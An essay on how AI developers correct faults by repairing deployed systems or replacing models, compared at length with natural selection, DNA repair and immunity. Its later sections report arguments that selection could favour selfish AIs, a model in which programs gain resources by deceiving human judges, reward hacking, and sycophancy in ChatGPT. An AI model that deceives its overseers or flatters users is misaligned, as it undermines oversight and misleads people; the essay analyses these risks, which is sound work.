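# Correcting AI by replacing model generations or by repairing deployed systems

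## Two ways to correct an AI system: replace the model or repair it

A company that finds a fault in its AI system can repair the system people are already using, or leave it alone and correct the fault in the next one. Natural selection works only in the second way, because a badly adapted animal stays badly adapted for life and any improvement shows up in later generations. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it overnight. In practice, companies do both, and they often do something in between.

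The difference matters because a faulty model often stays in service alongside a better one. Once a developer has published a model for download, copies also sit on machines that the developer cannot reach. Whether a correction works therefore depends on what it changes and for which users. Judging this requires some knowledge of how developers make models and how the models reach users.

### How developers make a language model

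A language model is a neural network, a program that passes its input through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, given by a number called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as instructions, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A programmer can fix a bug in ordinary software by finding the faulty line and rewriting it, but a trained model has no such line, only weights, often billions of them. In the strict sense, a model is one particular set of trained weights, so two different sets are two models even when a company sells both under one name.

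The work starts with pretraining, in which the network learns broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Post-training then turns this base model into something people can use. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT does this. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and others by existing models (training data written by a model is called synthetic data). Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them according to a set of reward signals, and the training procedure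 adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How much each signal counts shapes the model's final behaviour, so a poorly chosen balance can produce a fault that no one intended.

How easily a developer can remove a fault probably depends on where it comes from. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change afterwards. Developers can filter harmful material out of the training data beforehand, but they may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train again from scratch.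 To fix an irritating tone, by contrast, a company can keep the base model and redo the post-training.

New models can build on earlier ones. Developers can keep fine-tuning an existing model instead of repeating pretraining, or they can use distillation, in which they train one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Models that share weights, training data or reward signals, or that learned from one another's outputs, form a lineage. Developers build a lineage so that skills carry over from one model to another, but faults may carry over too.

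### How a model reaches its users

Most people don't handle a model's weights directly. They use a deployed system, meaning a model together with its instructions, filters, routing and tools. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The instructions are usually a system prompt, text that the operator places at the start of every conversation. Filters block harmful requests or answers, and a router selects the model that handles each request.

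In a hosted application such as ChatGPT, the company runs all of this on its own computers and can change any part of it. Providers offer firms that build software on a model an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. These firms tend to want more stability, and they can often ask for a snapshot, a dated version of the model that stays available after newer versions appear. Anthropic promises in its Claude documentation (*Model IDs and versioning*) that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and that an updated version gets a new ID.

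Some model names, however, are only pointers. For certain older Claude models, a short name without a date points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" similarly go to "gpt-5.6-sol". A customer who relies on a pointer can end up with different weights without changing any code.

Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. People can run these models on their own machines and fine-tune, merge or compress them to make derivatives, which others can build on in turn. The developer cannot shut down derivatives stored on other people's machines. Some providers of hosted models also let customers make derivatives by fine-tuning, but the provider keeps control of them. OpenAI, for example, schedules fine-tuned versions to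 shut down together with their base models, according to its deprecations page.

### Four kinds of correction

The quickest correction is an **external repair**, which leaves the weights unchanged. The company edits the system prompt, adds a filter or sends certain requests to a different model. Such a change can be very small and can go out within hours. Willison (2025) recorded one in which OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

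An external repair changes what stands between the model and the user, and leaves the fault in the model. Which copies it reaches depends on the part that changes. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically edits the prompt behind its Claude apps, but those edits do not apply to its API. Changes to the safety classifiers or the router can affect API customers too. Anthropic warns them that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour even though the weights are the same, so a snapshot's behaviour is not completely fixed. A downloaded copy gets none of these changes unless its owner installs them. Casper and colleagues add that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable an external filter, even one that the developer released alongside them.

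In **weight repair**, the developer changes the existing model's weights to remove the fault while trying to keep the rest of its behaviour, for example by fine-tuning it on corrected answers. Changing the weights is not hard in itself. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. It is hard to remove the fault without changing anything else, and to make the change last. Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which further fine-tuning, even with no bad intent, brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released.

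Repairing a model's weights takes longer than adding a line to a prompt, because the developer has to prepare data, train, and then test the whole model again. The developer can use the repaired weights in its own app as soon as they pass the tests. Under a policy like Anthropic's, though, the old snapshot keeps the old weights and the repaired version gets its own ID. People with downloaded copies have to download the new version themselves, and the developer cannot make them do so.

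**Replacement** moves users to a different model that lacks the fault. Often this is a new generation, a newly trained model released to take over from an earlier one. Replacement is likely to be the slowest of the four if the new model does not exist yet, but the switch may be quick if a suitable model is already running. Either way, the system's whole behaviour may change along with the fault, and OpenAI advises its API customers to run representative requests on both models before they switch.

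The company decides when users of its app move to a new model. Customers using a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, can switch when they choose, until the provider retires it and stops serving it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Downloaded copies of a model keep working after it is retired.

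A **rollback** is a form of replacement that returns a hosted service to an earlier set of weights. It only helps if an earlier model exists that lacks the fault, and users lose whatever the newer weights did better. It can be fast. OpenAI took around 24 hours to roll back a GPT-4o update in April 2025, after changing the prompt the night before as a stopgap. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, whose release the company could not have reversed. A model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which will stop many casual users from downloading it but does not remove the copies people already have.

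### One invented fault in three places

A hypothetical company releases a model called Heron in March. Heron has one flaw. When it gives doses of liquid medicine, it sometimes writes "tablespoon" instead of "teaspoon", so a parent reads a dose three times too high. The company runs Heron in its own app, sells API access to a snapshot named heron-march, and has published the weights.

A user reports that heron-march is giving wrong doses in tablespoons. The same day, the company adds a line to its app's system prompt telling the model to give every dose in millilitres. The wrong doses mostly stop in the app, but the model itself hasn't changed. Tablespoons still appear in answers to customers of a pharmacy chain that calls heron-march from its own website with its own prompt, and to patients of a clinic that downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them to answer in Portuguese.

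Three weeks later the company finishes a fine-tuned version that gets the doses right. It uses this version in the app, still under the name Heron, and offers it to API customers as heron-may. The pharmacy chain tested its whole website against heron-march and has not noticed the fault, so it sees no reason to do the work of switching. It stays on heron-march until the autumn, when the company retires that snapshot, but the clinic's derivative keeps running.

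Meanwhile the company has been training Heron 2, partly on answers that the March model wrote. Some of those answers may have been about medicine, so the company will have to test whether Heron 2 has picked up the confusion over spoons. If it forgets to, the fault could reappear in Heron 2 after everyone has stopped looking for it.

When did the company correct the fault? One could honestly answer Monday evening, three weeks later, the autumn, or never.

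### What counts as the system

Whether the fault was corrected depends on whether one counts the weights, the service or all the copies. The March weights never changed, so on a strict view the company replaced that model rather than correcting it. The service improved, first through an external repair and then through new weights. Among the copies, the fault remains as long as somebody runs the March model or a derivative that still has it.

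Product names make it easy to confuse a product with the model it runs. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the following year released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness under the same name. Each update involved new post-training, so the name covered at least six sets of weights. The model's name can also change while the product stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026. People who received it were still using ChatGPT, but with a different model.

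In weight repair, the developer starts from the existing weights and tries to preserve everything except the fault, which is why it counts as repair. But the result is a new set of weights, which helps users only once it replaces the old set, so a company can repair its service by replacing its model. The comparison with natural selection therefore depends on what corresponds to the animal. If it is the weights, a hosted update looks like one generation giving way to another, but if it is the service, the same update looks more like recovery from an illness.

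Determining which kind of correction works requires evidence on three questions. The first is whether developers can repair a trained model so that the fault is gone from the weights and the rest still works. If they can do this reliably, waiting for the next generation is mostly a matter of convenience. The second is whether successors inherit faults from the models they come from, through shared weights, data, reward signals or outputs. If they do, a replacement may bring back the old fault. The third is how much people still use the unfixed copies. A faulty snapshot that nobody uses does no harm, but a popular download can keep giving wrong answers for years after its developer has moved on to a better model.

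## What natural selection corrects and what it leaves alone

Natural selection improves only later generations, but living animals can heal cuts, recover from infections and learn from mistakes because selection acted on their ancestors. An analogy between evolution and AI training should distinguish selection from the abilities it has produced.

### How selection changes a population

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions, which Arthur (2026) restates in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies and behaviour. Some variants survive and reproduce better than others in a given environment. Offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. The population keeps changing as long as all three conditions hold.

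The textbook case is the peppered moth, whose population became mostly dark in the sooty parts of industrial England. The light moths stayed light, but many were eaten before they could breed, so more of the next generation were dark. Stephanie Keep explains this in *Misconception Monday*, a column for teachers from the American National Center for Science Education, to correct the many students who conclude that the light moths turned dark when the pollution came.

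Lewontin named this difference in "Darwin's Revolution", a 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books. In transformational change, a group changes because each of its members changes in a similar way. Stars evolve this way because each passes through the same stages between birth and burning out. The Harvard class of 1950 also changes this way, getting greyer and flabbier because its members do. Lamarck, writing before Darwin, thought species changed this way too, through the striving of individual animals. In variational change, the members differ from the start, and the mix shifts as some kinds die out and others multiply. Houseflies became resistant to the insecticide DDT because it killed the sensitive flies and left the resistant ones to breed.

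Either process can produce the same average. If the flies in a barn tolerate twice as much DDT as the flies of ten years ago, every fly may have become more tolerant, or the less tolerant ones may have died. To find out which, one would have to follow individual flies. Lewontin added that in the variational case the differences arise at random with respect to their effects, so needing a resistance mutation doesn't make a fly more likely to get one.

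Selection can therefore correct a fault only if a better variant already exists or happens to arise, and only if the difference affects reproduction. Even then it may fail. Lewontin listed several ways a population can change without becoming better adapted. In a small population, a harmful trait can take over by chance. A gene can spread because it is on the same chromosome as a useful one. Some traits are side effects with no use of their own, like the redness of blood, which comes from the structure of the molecule that carries oxygen.

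### A lethal gene that takes 100 generations to halve

Some arithmetic shows how slowly selection can work and whom it benefits. People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and the different versions of a gene are called alleles. Suppose that a recessive allele, a, kills every child who has two copies but does not harm carriers, who have one copy and one normal allele, A.

Let q be the share of all copies of the gene that are a, and let p = 1 − q be the share that are A. If people mate at random, newborns have the genotypes AA, Aa and aa in the ratio p² : 2pq : q². Thompson et al. start from the same ratio in a spreadsheet model that follows a lethal mutation from one generation to the next. All the aa children die, which leaves p² + 2pq of the original births, or p(1 + q). Half of the carriers' copies are a, so the new frequency is

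q' = pq / [p(1 + q)] = q/(1 + q).

Inverting the fraction gives 1/q' = 1/q + 1, so 1/q grows by exactly one each generation. The number of generations between two frequencies is therefore the difference between their reciprocals. At a frequency of 1%, 1/q is 100, and at 0.5% it is 200, so the fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 100 generations. The genetics text *3.2 Selection against the recessive* gives the same figure. At 25 years per human generation, that is 2,500 years, and the next halving, to 0.25%, takes twice as long.

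Selection removes a rare allele slowly, even if it kills everyone who has two copies, because hardly anyone has two. At a frequency of 1%, 99 out of every 100 copies are in healthy carriers, where selection has no effect on them. A common lethal allele declines much faster. If half of all copies of the gene were a, the share would drop to a third in a single generation.

In a population with a million births per generation, about 100 children die of the disease in the first generation and about 25 in the last. About 5,000 die in between. The disease becomes four times rarer, although no affected child ever recovers. From the rates alone, this decline could be mistaken for the effect of a treatment.

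The formula assumes a very large population, no new mutations and perfectly healthy carriers. If carriers left just 2% fewer offspring than other people, the fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 26 generations rather than 100. New mutations slow the fall by adding copies of the allele, and the fall stops when gains and losses balance. *Influence of Dominance and Drift on Lethal Mutations in Human Populations* (Waxman and Overall, 2020) estimates how long a lethal allele takes to reach that balance. Animal breeders can speed up the fall by testing for carriers and not breeding from them, though this doesn't cure any animal. According to *3.2 Selection against the recessive*, testing only the males is often enough, since many herds have fewer males than females.

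### Does selection explain why one animal has its traits?

Natural selection saved none of the sick children, but it may explain why a particular survivor is healthy. Philosophers have argued about this since 1984, when Elliott Sober denied in *The Nature of Selection* that it does. Cheng (2025), in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, retells Sober's example of a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not why Sam, one of the children, can read, since he could read before he came in.

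Sober made the argument more precise in 1995 with a small family tree, which Birch (2012) analyses step by step in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*. Each organism in the tree has one parent, and selection favours trait G over trait B. Organism 2 leaves no offspring. Organism 3 has G and leaves two offspring, organisms 4 and 5, which also have G. If selection had favoured B instead, organism 3 might have died childless, and organism 4 would never have existed. Or organism 3 might have reproduced anyway, and organism 4 would still have G. Organism 4 does not end up with B in either case. Sober concluded that selection explains why the population contains G organisms, but not why organism 4 has G rather than B.

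Karen Neander objected that Sober had overlooked cumulative selection, in which each improvement builds on earlier ones. Arthur, who favours her side, illustrates its importance with a combination lock borrowed from Richard Dawkins. The lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each. Opening it by trying one random combination per second would take about 10²⁵ years on average. If every correct letter stays in place once it turns up, it takes about ten minutes. An eye is a bit like the full combination. If selection had not preserved the partial eyes of earlier animals, almost certainly no hawk could have inherited genes for a good eye. So past selection seems to help explain why this hawk can see.

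This is a strong argument about where eyes come from, but it may not apply to this particular hawk. Cheng reports Denis Walsh's point that two claims are easily confused in English. One is that selection explains why there is an animal with the trait. The other is that selection explains why a particular animal has the trait. Neander's argument supports the first claim, but Sober denied only the second.

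Birch tries to defend the second claim by criticising Sober's test, on which a cause counts only if changing it alone would have brought about the other outcome. He imagines being stuck in London on the way to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the drivers are on strike in Paris. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would get him there on its own, so by Sober's test neither fact helps to explain why he is stuck. The same problem arises if predators kill every pale moth before it can breed. A dark moth could not have had pale parents and still exist, so the test absurdly makes the parents' genes irrelevant to the moth's colour.

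Birch prefers a test by the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to imagine the most plausible way the other outcome could have happened and list what would have had to be different. For an insect that looks like a stick to look like a leaf instead, its ancestors would probably have had to pass through intermediate forms that predators quickly found. Selection would have had to be different, so it belongs on the list.

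Cheng is not persuaded, and agrees with Joeri Witteveen's reply, which denied both that the biological cases resemble the blocked journey and that Strevens's test supports Birch. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate*, raises another difficulty, about what counts as the same individual. We can say that a runner would have finished the race if she had trained harder, because the two versions of her share a past. It is unclear what would make the leaf-like insect the same insect as the stick-like one after a hundred generations of different selection. Sober's defenders usually assume that an organism could not have had different parents. His opponents need their own rule for identifying individuals, and Helgeson argues that they haven't supplied one.

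Sober seems to have the better case on the narrow question, at least where traits pass only from parent to offspring. Neander's point about how complex traits come to exist also stands. Their disagreement matters less for correction, because neither thinks that selection changes an organism after its life has begun. Selection among a hawk's ancestors may explain why it has eyes, but selection won't give sight to a hawk that hatches blind.

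### How living bodies correct themselves

Each human cell suffers damage to its DNA thousands of times a day. DNA has two matching strands, so enzymes can cut a damaged piece out of one strand and use the other as a guide to rebuild it. People with xeroderma pigmentosum, an inherited disorder, lack part of this machinery, and many develop skin cancer as children because sunlight damages their DNA faster than their cells can repair it.

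But this kind of repair only restores what was there before. If a child inherits two copies of a lethal allele, both strands of each copy carry the fault and match, so the enzymes preserve it.

The immune system can do more, because it gives an animal defences it did not have at birth. The body makes millions of B cells, a type of white blood cell, and assembles the antibody gene in each one partly at random. When a microbe gets in, the cells whose antibodies stick to it start to multiply. Their antibody genes mutate quickly as they divide, and the cells that bind the microbe more tightly are more likely to survive and divide again. Some of their descendants remain for years as memory cells. Immunologists call this clonal selection, and it meets all of Lewontin's conditions, with cells in place of organisms. The variational change among the cells produces a transformational change in the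 animal, which becomes immune within weeks.

So selection can correct a living individual if it acts on the cells inside them. In rare cases it has cured an inherited disease. WHIM syndrome is an immune disorder in which a mutation keeps too many white blood cells in the bone marrow. In 2015 David McDermott and colleagues described a woman who had had it since childhood but recovered. A chromosome in one of her blood stem cells had shattered and lost the faulty copy of the gene, and that cell's descendants had taken over much of her blood production. She was extraordinarily lucky, because a mutant cell that outgrows its neighbours more often causes cancer.

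Learning corrects an animal's behaviour during its lifetime, without changing its genes. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid that food from then on, because the experience changed connections between its nerve cells.

Selection produced these abilities by favouring ancestors that repaired damage, resisted infection or remembered things a little better than their rivals. The abilities can work even against an injury or microbe that did not exist in the ancestors' time. Such general abilities are most useful against dangers that change faster than a species can evolve. Some bacteria divide every half hour, so a defence that improved only once in a human generation would always be out of date.

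### Why most corrections end with the body

A woman who recovers from measles is usually immune for life, but her children do not inherit this lifelong immunity. In most animals, eggs and sperm come from the germ line, a line of cells that separates from the rest of the body early in development. Memory cells in the blood and new connections in the brain form outside the germ line, so they are not passed on. DNA repair within the germ line does affect children, because they do not inherit mutations that enzymes prevent in the egg.

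Parents also pass things to their offspring by other routes. Mothers pass antibodies to their babies through the placenta and in milk, though the protection from the placenta fades within months. Chemical marks that switch genes on or off sometimes pass to offspring too. Pilar Cubas and colleagues showed in 1999 that such a mark, rather than a change in the DNA sequence, causes an unusually symmetrical form of the toadflax flower that Linnaeus described in the 18th century. Mammals erase most of these marks between generations, so this route is probably minor for them.

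Bacteria are a bigger exception. A bacterium can pick up a gene from a neighbour, even one of another species, and pass it on when it divides. Cheng uses this against Sober. If past selection had eliminated the gene from the donor's species, the same recipient would have gone without it, so selection explains why this individual has the gene. Brian McLoone, who defends Sober's position, replies that a bacterium without the gene would be a different bacterium. Cheng finds this strained, because the new gene is only a tiny part of the genome, and nobody would call a virus the parent of a bacterium that took in some of its genes. He makes a similar case for animals that pick up microbes during their lives. If selection has made one strain common and that strain affects its host's traits, selection among the microbes helps explain those traits.

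Some organisms can be seen as either an individual or a population. Pando is a grove of quaking aspen that has spread by producing genetically identical stems for thousands of years or more. Arthur argues that such an organism can adapt without reproducing. It needs features that vary at random, some states that last longer than others, and a rate of variation low enough that it doesn't lose its gains. One could reply that the stems are the population, and that selection among them corrects the grove much as selection among B cells corrects the animal.

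Learning spreads furthest, because animals copy one another. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders, and people can also write down what they learn. Phenylketonuria, a recessive disorder, caused severe brain damage in most children who had it until doctors found in the 1950s that a special diet prevents most of the harm. The children now stay well and the allele remains in the population, the reverse of what happens in the lethal allele example. If anything, the allele may become slightly more common, because more of these children grow up to have families.

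### When repair costs more than it returns

The disposable soma theory, which Thomas Kirkwood proposed in 1977, tries to explain why bodies that can repair themselves still wear out. The soma is the whole body apart from the germ line. Repairing it takes energy that an animal could otherwise put into growth and offspring. Most wild animals die of hunger, cold, infection or predators, so few would live long enough to benefit from a body that could last forever. Selection should therefore favour enough repair to keep an animal in good shape for about as long as it is likely to survive, and leave the rest of the energy for reproduction. The germ line needs more careful upkeep, because errors in it would build up over the generations.

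If mice had a one-in-ten chance of surviving each year, only one in a thousand would reach its third birthday. Suppose a gene kept them healthy after that age but used energy that would have produced one pup in twenty. Every breeding mouse with the gene would have fewer pups, and almost none would live long enough to benefit. The same gene might be worthwhile for a seabird with a 90% chance of surviving each year, because about a third of the birds would reach the age of ten.

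The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Steven Austad found in 1993 that opossums on an island with few predators aged more slowly, and had smaller litters, than opossums on the mainland. But in 2004, David Reznick and colleagues found that guppies from rivers with many predators lived longer in the laboratory than guppies from safer waters, contrary to the simple version of the theory. The effect probably depends on which animals the predators catch and how much food that leaves for the rest. The theory explains why repair has limits more convincingly than it predicts how long a species will live.

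Selection among organisms changes how common each inherited variant is, but it leaves living organisms with the variants they already have. It has also produced bodies that can fix many of their own faults, sometimes by selection among their own cells, so it is too strong to say that evolution never corrects individuals. Most of these corrections are lost when the body dies. The exceptions are those that reach the germ line, pass from one microbe to another, or can be learned by others.

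## Arguments about whether AI development works like selection

AI companies drop some models and base later ones on others. People disagree about whether this amounts to natural selection, and about what follows if it does. Most people in this debate want to know whether future AIs will turn against humans, but their arguments also bear on how faults are removed from a model or its descendants.

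### Wild animals or farm animals

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI whether or not developers want it to. Boudry and Friederich summarise and criticise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the ones that do well. Natural selection tends to produce creatures that look after themselves at the expense of others, so Hendrycks expects the most influential AIs to be selfish too. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread, regardless of what happens inside it.

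Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will probably make more money, and other firms will want one like it. A scrupulous firm can refuse, but it may lose customers to firms that don't. If Hendrycks is right, it isn't enough for some developers to build safe AIs. He also thinks the process could be quick, because AI generations can be far shorter than human ones.

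Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents, copying is faithful but not perfect, and populations change in small steps. Slime molds and growing empires meet some of these criteria and fail others. They argue that AI development is far from the clearest cases.

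AI development and biological evolution differ in where variation comes from. When a cell copies its DNA, a few errors survive its proofreading, and these supply evolution with new variants. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear what the equivalent would be for AI. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so the differences between today's models must come mainly from developers changing the data, the design or the training. These changes can be large, since engineers can redesign a system from scratch if they have some idea of what the new design will do.

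Inheritance in AI development also differs from inheritance in most animals, which get nearly all their genes from their parents. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so a useful technique can spread across the industry even if the company that invented it goes bankrupt. Bacteria swap genes in a similar way. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection has less influence as lineages mix like this.

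The two philosophers think the most important difference is that intelligent people direct AI development. They compare it to domestication, in which breeders choose the animals that suit them, often the docile and obedient ones. Competition alone doesn't change this. Sheepdog breeders compete hard, and the result is better sheepdogs, not fiercer ones. The philosophers accept part of Hendrycks's argument, agreeing that superintelligent AIs could become a grave danger if they ever "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

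This is a good reply to the claim that selfish AIs are inevitable, but breeders also get traits they didn't want. Breeding bulldogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever model its users rate most highly may end up with one that flatters them.

The comparison with breeding also doesn't solve the problem of correction, because choosing which animals breed doesn't cure any of them. AI developers would have the same limitation if they could only choose among models, but they can also modify a model they already have.

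### How much of an improvement is selection?

Selection can occur but account for little of the change between generations. An equation that George Price published in 1972 separates the change due to selection from the change due to everything else. Harris (2026) derives this equation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* before turning to AI.

Take any trait z, such as the percentage of answers that a model gets wrong. Let f be a model's fitness, which for AI can mean the amount of computing power that people give to its successors, and let f̄ be the average fitness. Let z′ be the average value of the trait among a model's successors. Between one generation and the next, the average of z changes by

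Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z),

where the second average counts each parent in proportion to its fitness. The covariance in the first term measures selection. It is negative if the models that make more mistakes leave fewer successors. The second term measures how successors differ from their parents.

Suppose a company splits the work of calculating medicine doses equally between two models. Model A gets 10% of doses wrong and model B gets 20% wrong, so the average error rate is 15%. The company then gives A's successor three times as much of the work as B's. If the successors had the same error rates as the models they replaced, the average would fall to 12.5%. But engineers have also trained both successors on corrected doses, so A's successor gets 2% wrong and B's gets 4% wrong, and the average falls to 2.5%. Selection accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the improvement,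 and the training accounts for the other 10.

In biology, mutation usually works against selection, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. In AI development, engineers try to make the changes between generations serve their goals. Lewontin's conditions could therefore hold for AI even if selection explained only a small part of its progress. Hendrycks's argument depends on the stronger claim that selection among AIs will overpower developers' intentions.

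Neither term in the equation describes a model that changes while people are using it. A repair fits the equation only if the repaired model counts as the offspring of the faulty one. That follows the strict view that a model is a set of weights, and it makes a three-day repair indistinguishable from a new generation.

### If AIs design their successors

Engineers' intentions might matter less once AIs do most of the designing. Harris, of University College London, built his model for this situation. Each program in the model proposes descendants, and people decide how much computing power to give them. People therefore control fitness but not what the programs design.

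Harris arranges the possible programs in an infinite tree. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor quite unlike itself, and its descendants would almost never return to an earlier design. Even the number of programs that fit into one terabyte has more than two trillion digits.

Harris shows that such a process need not produce better and better programs. Suppose each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is a little worse than the last. People can cut off a bad line in favour of a better one, but here there is no better one, so fitness can fall to zero.

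In the model, a program's lineage exponent determines its long-run success. This exponent is the average factor by which the program's line of descendants grows per generation, and the average is geometric because growth multiplies. If one line grows by a factor of 1.5 every generation and another alternates between factors of 3 and 0.5, the second has the higher ordinary average, 1.75. But after ten generations, the first line is about 58 times its original size and the second is less than 8 times. A very capable program whose successors are often poor can therefore lose to a less capable but more dependable one.

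Harris then adds the conditions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. Harris proves that, under these conditions, average fitness rises towards the highest level that any program in the tree can reach or approach.

To see why, suppose η is 10% and the highest fitness is 2. The locked copies with fitness above 1.9 form one group, and all the other programs form a second. Lines in the first group grow by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. The second group grows more slowly because its weaker programs have a fitness of 1.9 or less, and its stronger ones lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the first group, which limits their contribution to their own group to a factor of 1.8. The first group eventually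 crowds out the second, and the same argument works for thresholds closer to 2. If fitness has no upper limit, the guarantee fails, because each new breakthrough can outnumber all the earlier locked copies and produce new duds.

A locked copy is rather like a snapshot of a hosted model, so the proof gives some theoretical support for keeping old versions that were good as fallbacks. But "good" here means only that people reward the program, and they can be wrong.

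Harris mainly warns about programs that gain resources by deceiving the people who judge them. In this part of the model, capability and deception evolve independently, and their contributions to fitness are added together. Suppose capability can add up to 10 points to a program's fitness and deception up to 3. The most capable honest program scores 10, but an equally capable deceiver can score 13. If the two earlier conditions hold, the population moves towards maximum capability and maximum deception.

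As a remedy, Harris proposes that people stop basing reproduction on human judgment and instead allocate resources by an objective measure, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking, but they would gain nothing by fooling a human judge. He presents this conclusion as provisional.

The remedy would be easier to apply to programming than to advice for someone whose father has just died, because a computer can't reliably mark the advice. Automated tests also tend to miss faults that nobody thought to test for, some of which a person reading the answers might notice. Another remedy is to get better at catching deception. If judges caught it often enough, deception would lower a program's fitness, and the same mathematics would favour honest programs.

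Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out communication between AIs, their reactions to people, and any merging or partial reuse of earlier programs, among other things. The last omission matters because developers already merge models and train them on one another's outputs. The model also doesn't include repairing a program that is already running. It shows what selection could do under conditions that are still quite different from how companies work.

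### What one generation passes to the next

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that evolution is a poor guide to AI because animals lose most of what they learn when they die. He was responding to the prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept earlier systems safe stop working. People who expect this often point out that evolution took millions of years to shape the human brain, and that human abilities then increased sharply in a tiny fraction of that time.

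Pope's explanation is that almost everything people learned was lost when they died, until culture let them pass some of it on to their children. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if teaching preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

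Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of tiny models, deleting them all and slightly adjusting the recipe. He grants that developers train each new AI from scratch, but points out that each leading model uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing the old computation wouldn't produce a jump like the human one.

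Some of Pope's critics doubt his account of evolution. They argue that animals could already pass on learning by means other than genes, such as imitation, so if passing on more was so valuable, it is strange that evolution didn't take more advantage of it. They suggest that fire, language or cooperation in large groups may have set off the rapid growth in human abilities, and that until someone knows which, nobody can be sure that AI lacks an equivalent. A possible answer is that animals' ways of passing on learning had already reached their limit. They gave each generation the same head start, whereas human culture could keep growing.

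Other critics say that Pope holds analogies to too high a standard. They argue that if human abilities had risen slowly and steadily, most people would take that as a reason to expect steady progress in AI, so the sudden rise should be some evidence for sudden progress. They add that AIs helping to train AIs closely resembles people teaching people. Pope accepts some similarity, but he expects a smaller jump because nothing would suddenly start a process so much faster than the one before it.

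The critics are probably right that evolution is some evidence, though weak, about sudden jumps in ability. But correction depends less on how fast abilities grow than on what developers pass on to later models, and they can clearly pass on a lot. Once a company has worked out why its model confuses teaspoons with tablespoons, it can write a test for the mistake and run it on every later model. It can keep both the test and the corrected training examples even if it throws away the faulty weights.

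What users teach a model is easier to lose. If someone corrects a chatbot's answer and then opens a new chat, the correction won't carry over unless the system has saved a note, because the weights haven't changed. The correction helps other people only if the developer collects and uses it. Otherwise, like a rat's lesson about bad food, it isn't passed on.

Synthetic data can also pass on an old model's mistakes, so transferring information more effectively between generations doesn't always improve correction. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

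### The case for optimism

An AI developer can read a complaint about wrong doses, reproduce the fault, form a theory about its cause and prepare training examples to fix it. Knowing what needs fixing makes the developer much more likely to find a fix. Natural selection involves no such investigation, and a fly that needs a particular mutation is no more likely to get it.

Hosting gives developers another advantage over natural selection. Millions of people may be using the same few sets of weights, so a single change can reach all of them, whereas natural selection cannot darken the wings of moths that are already alive.

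Pope is also optimistic about later generations. He lists eight methods for making AI behave as intended and eleven recent advances in what AI can do, and he doesn't expect any pairing of a method with an advance to fail catastrophically. If he is right, developers won't need a new way to correct models after each improvement. One could object that these methods and advances all came from systems of broadly similar ability. They provide some evidence about the next model, but less about a far more capable one.

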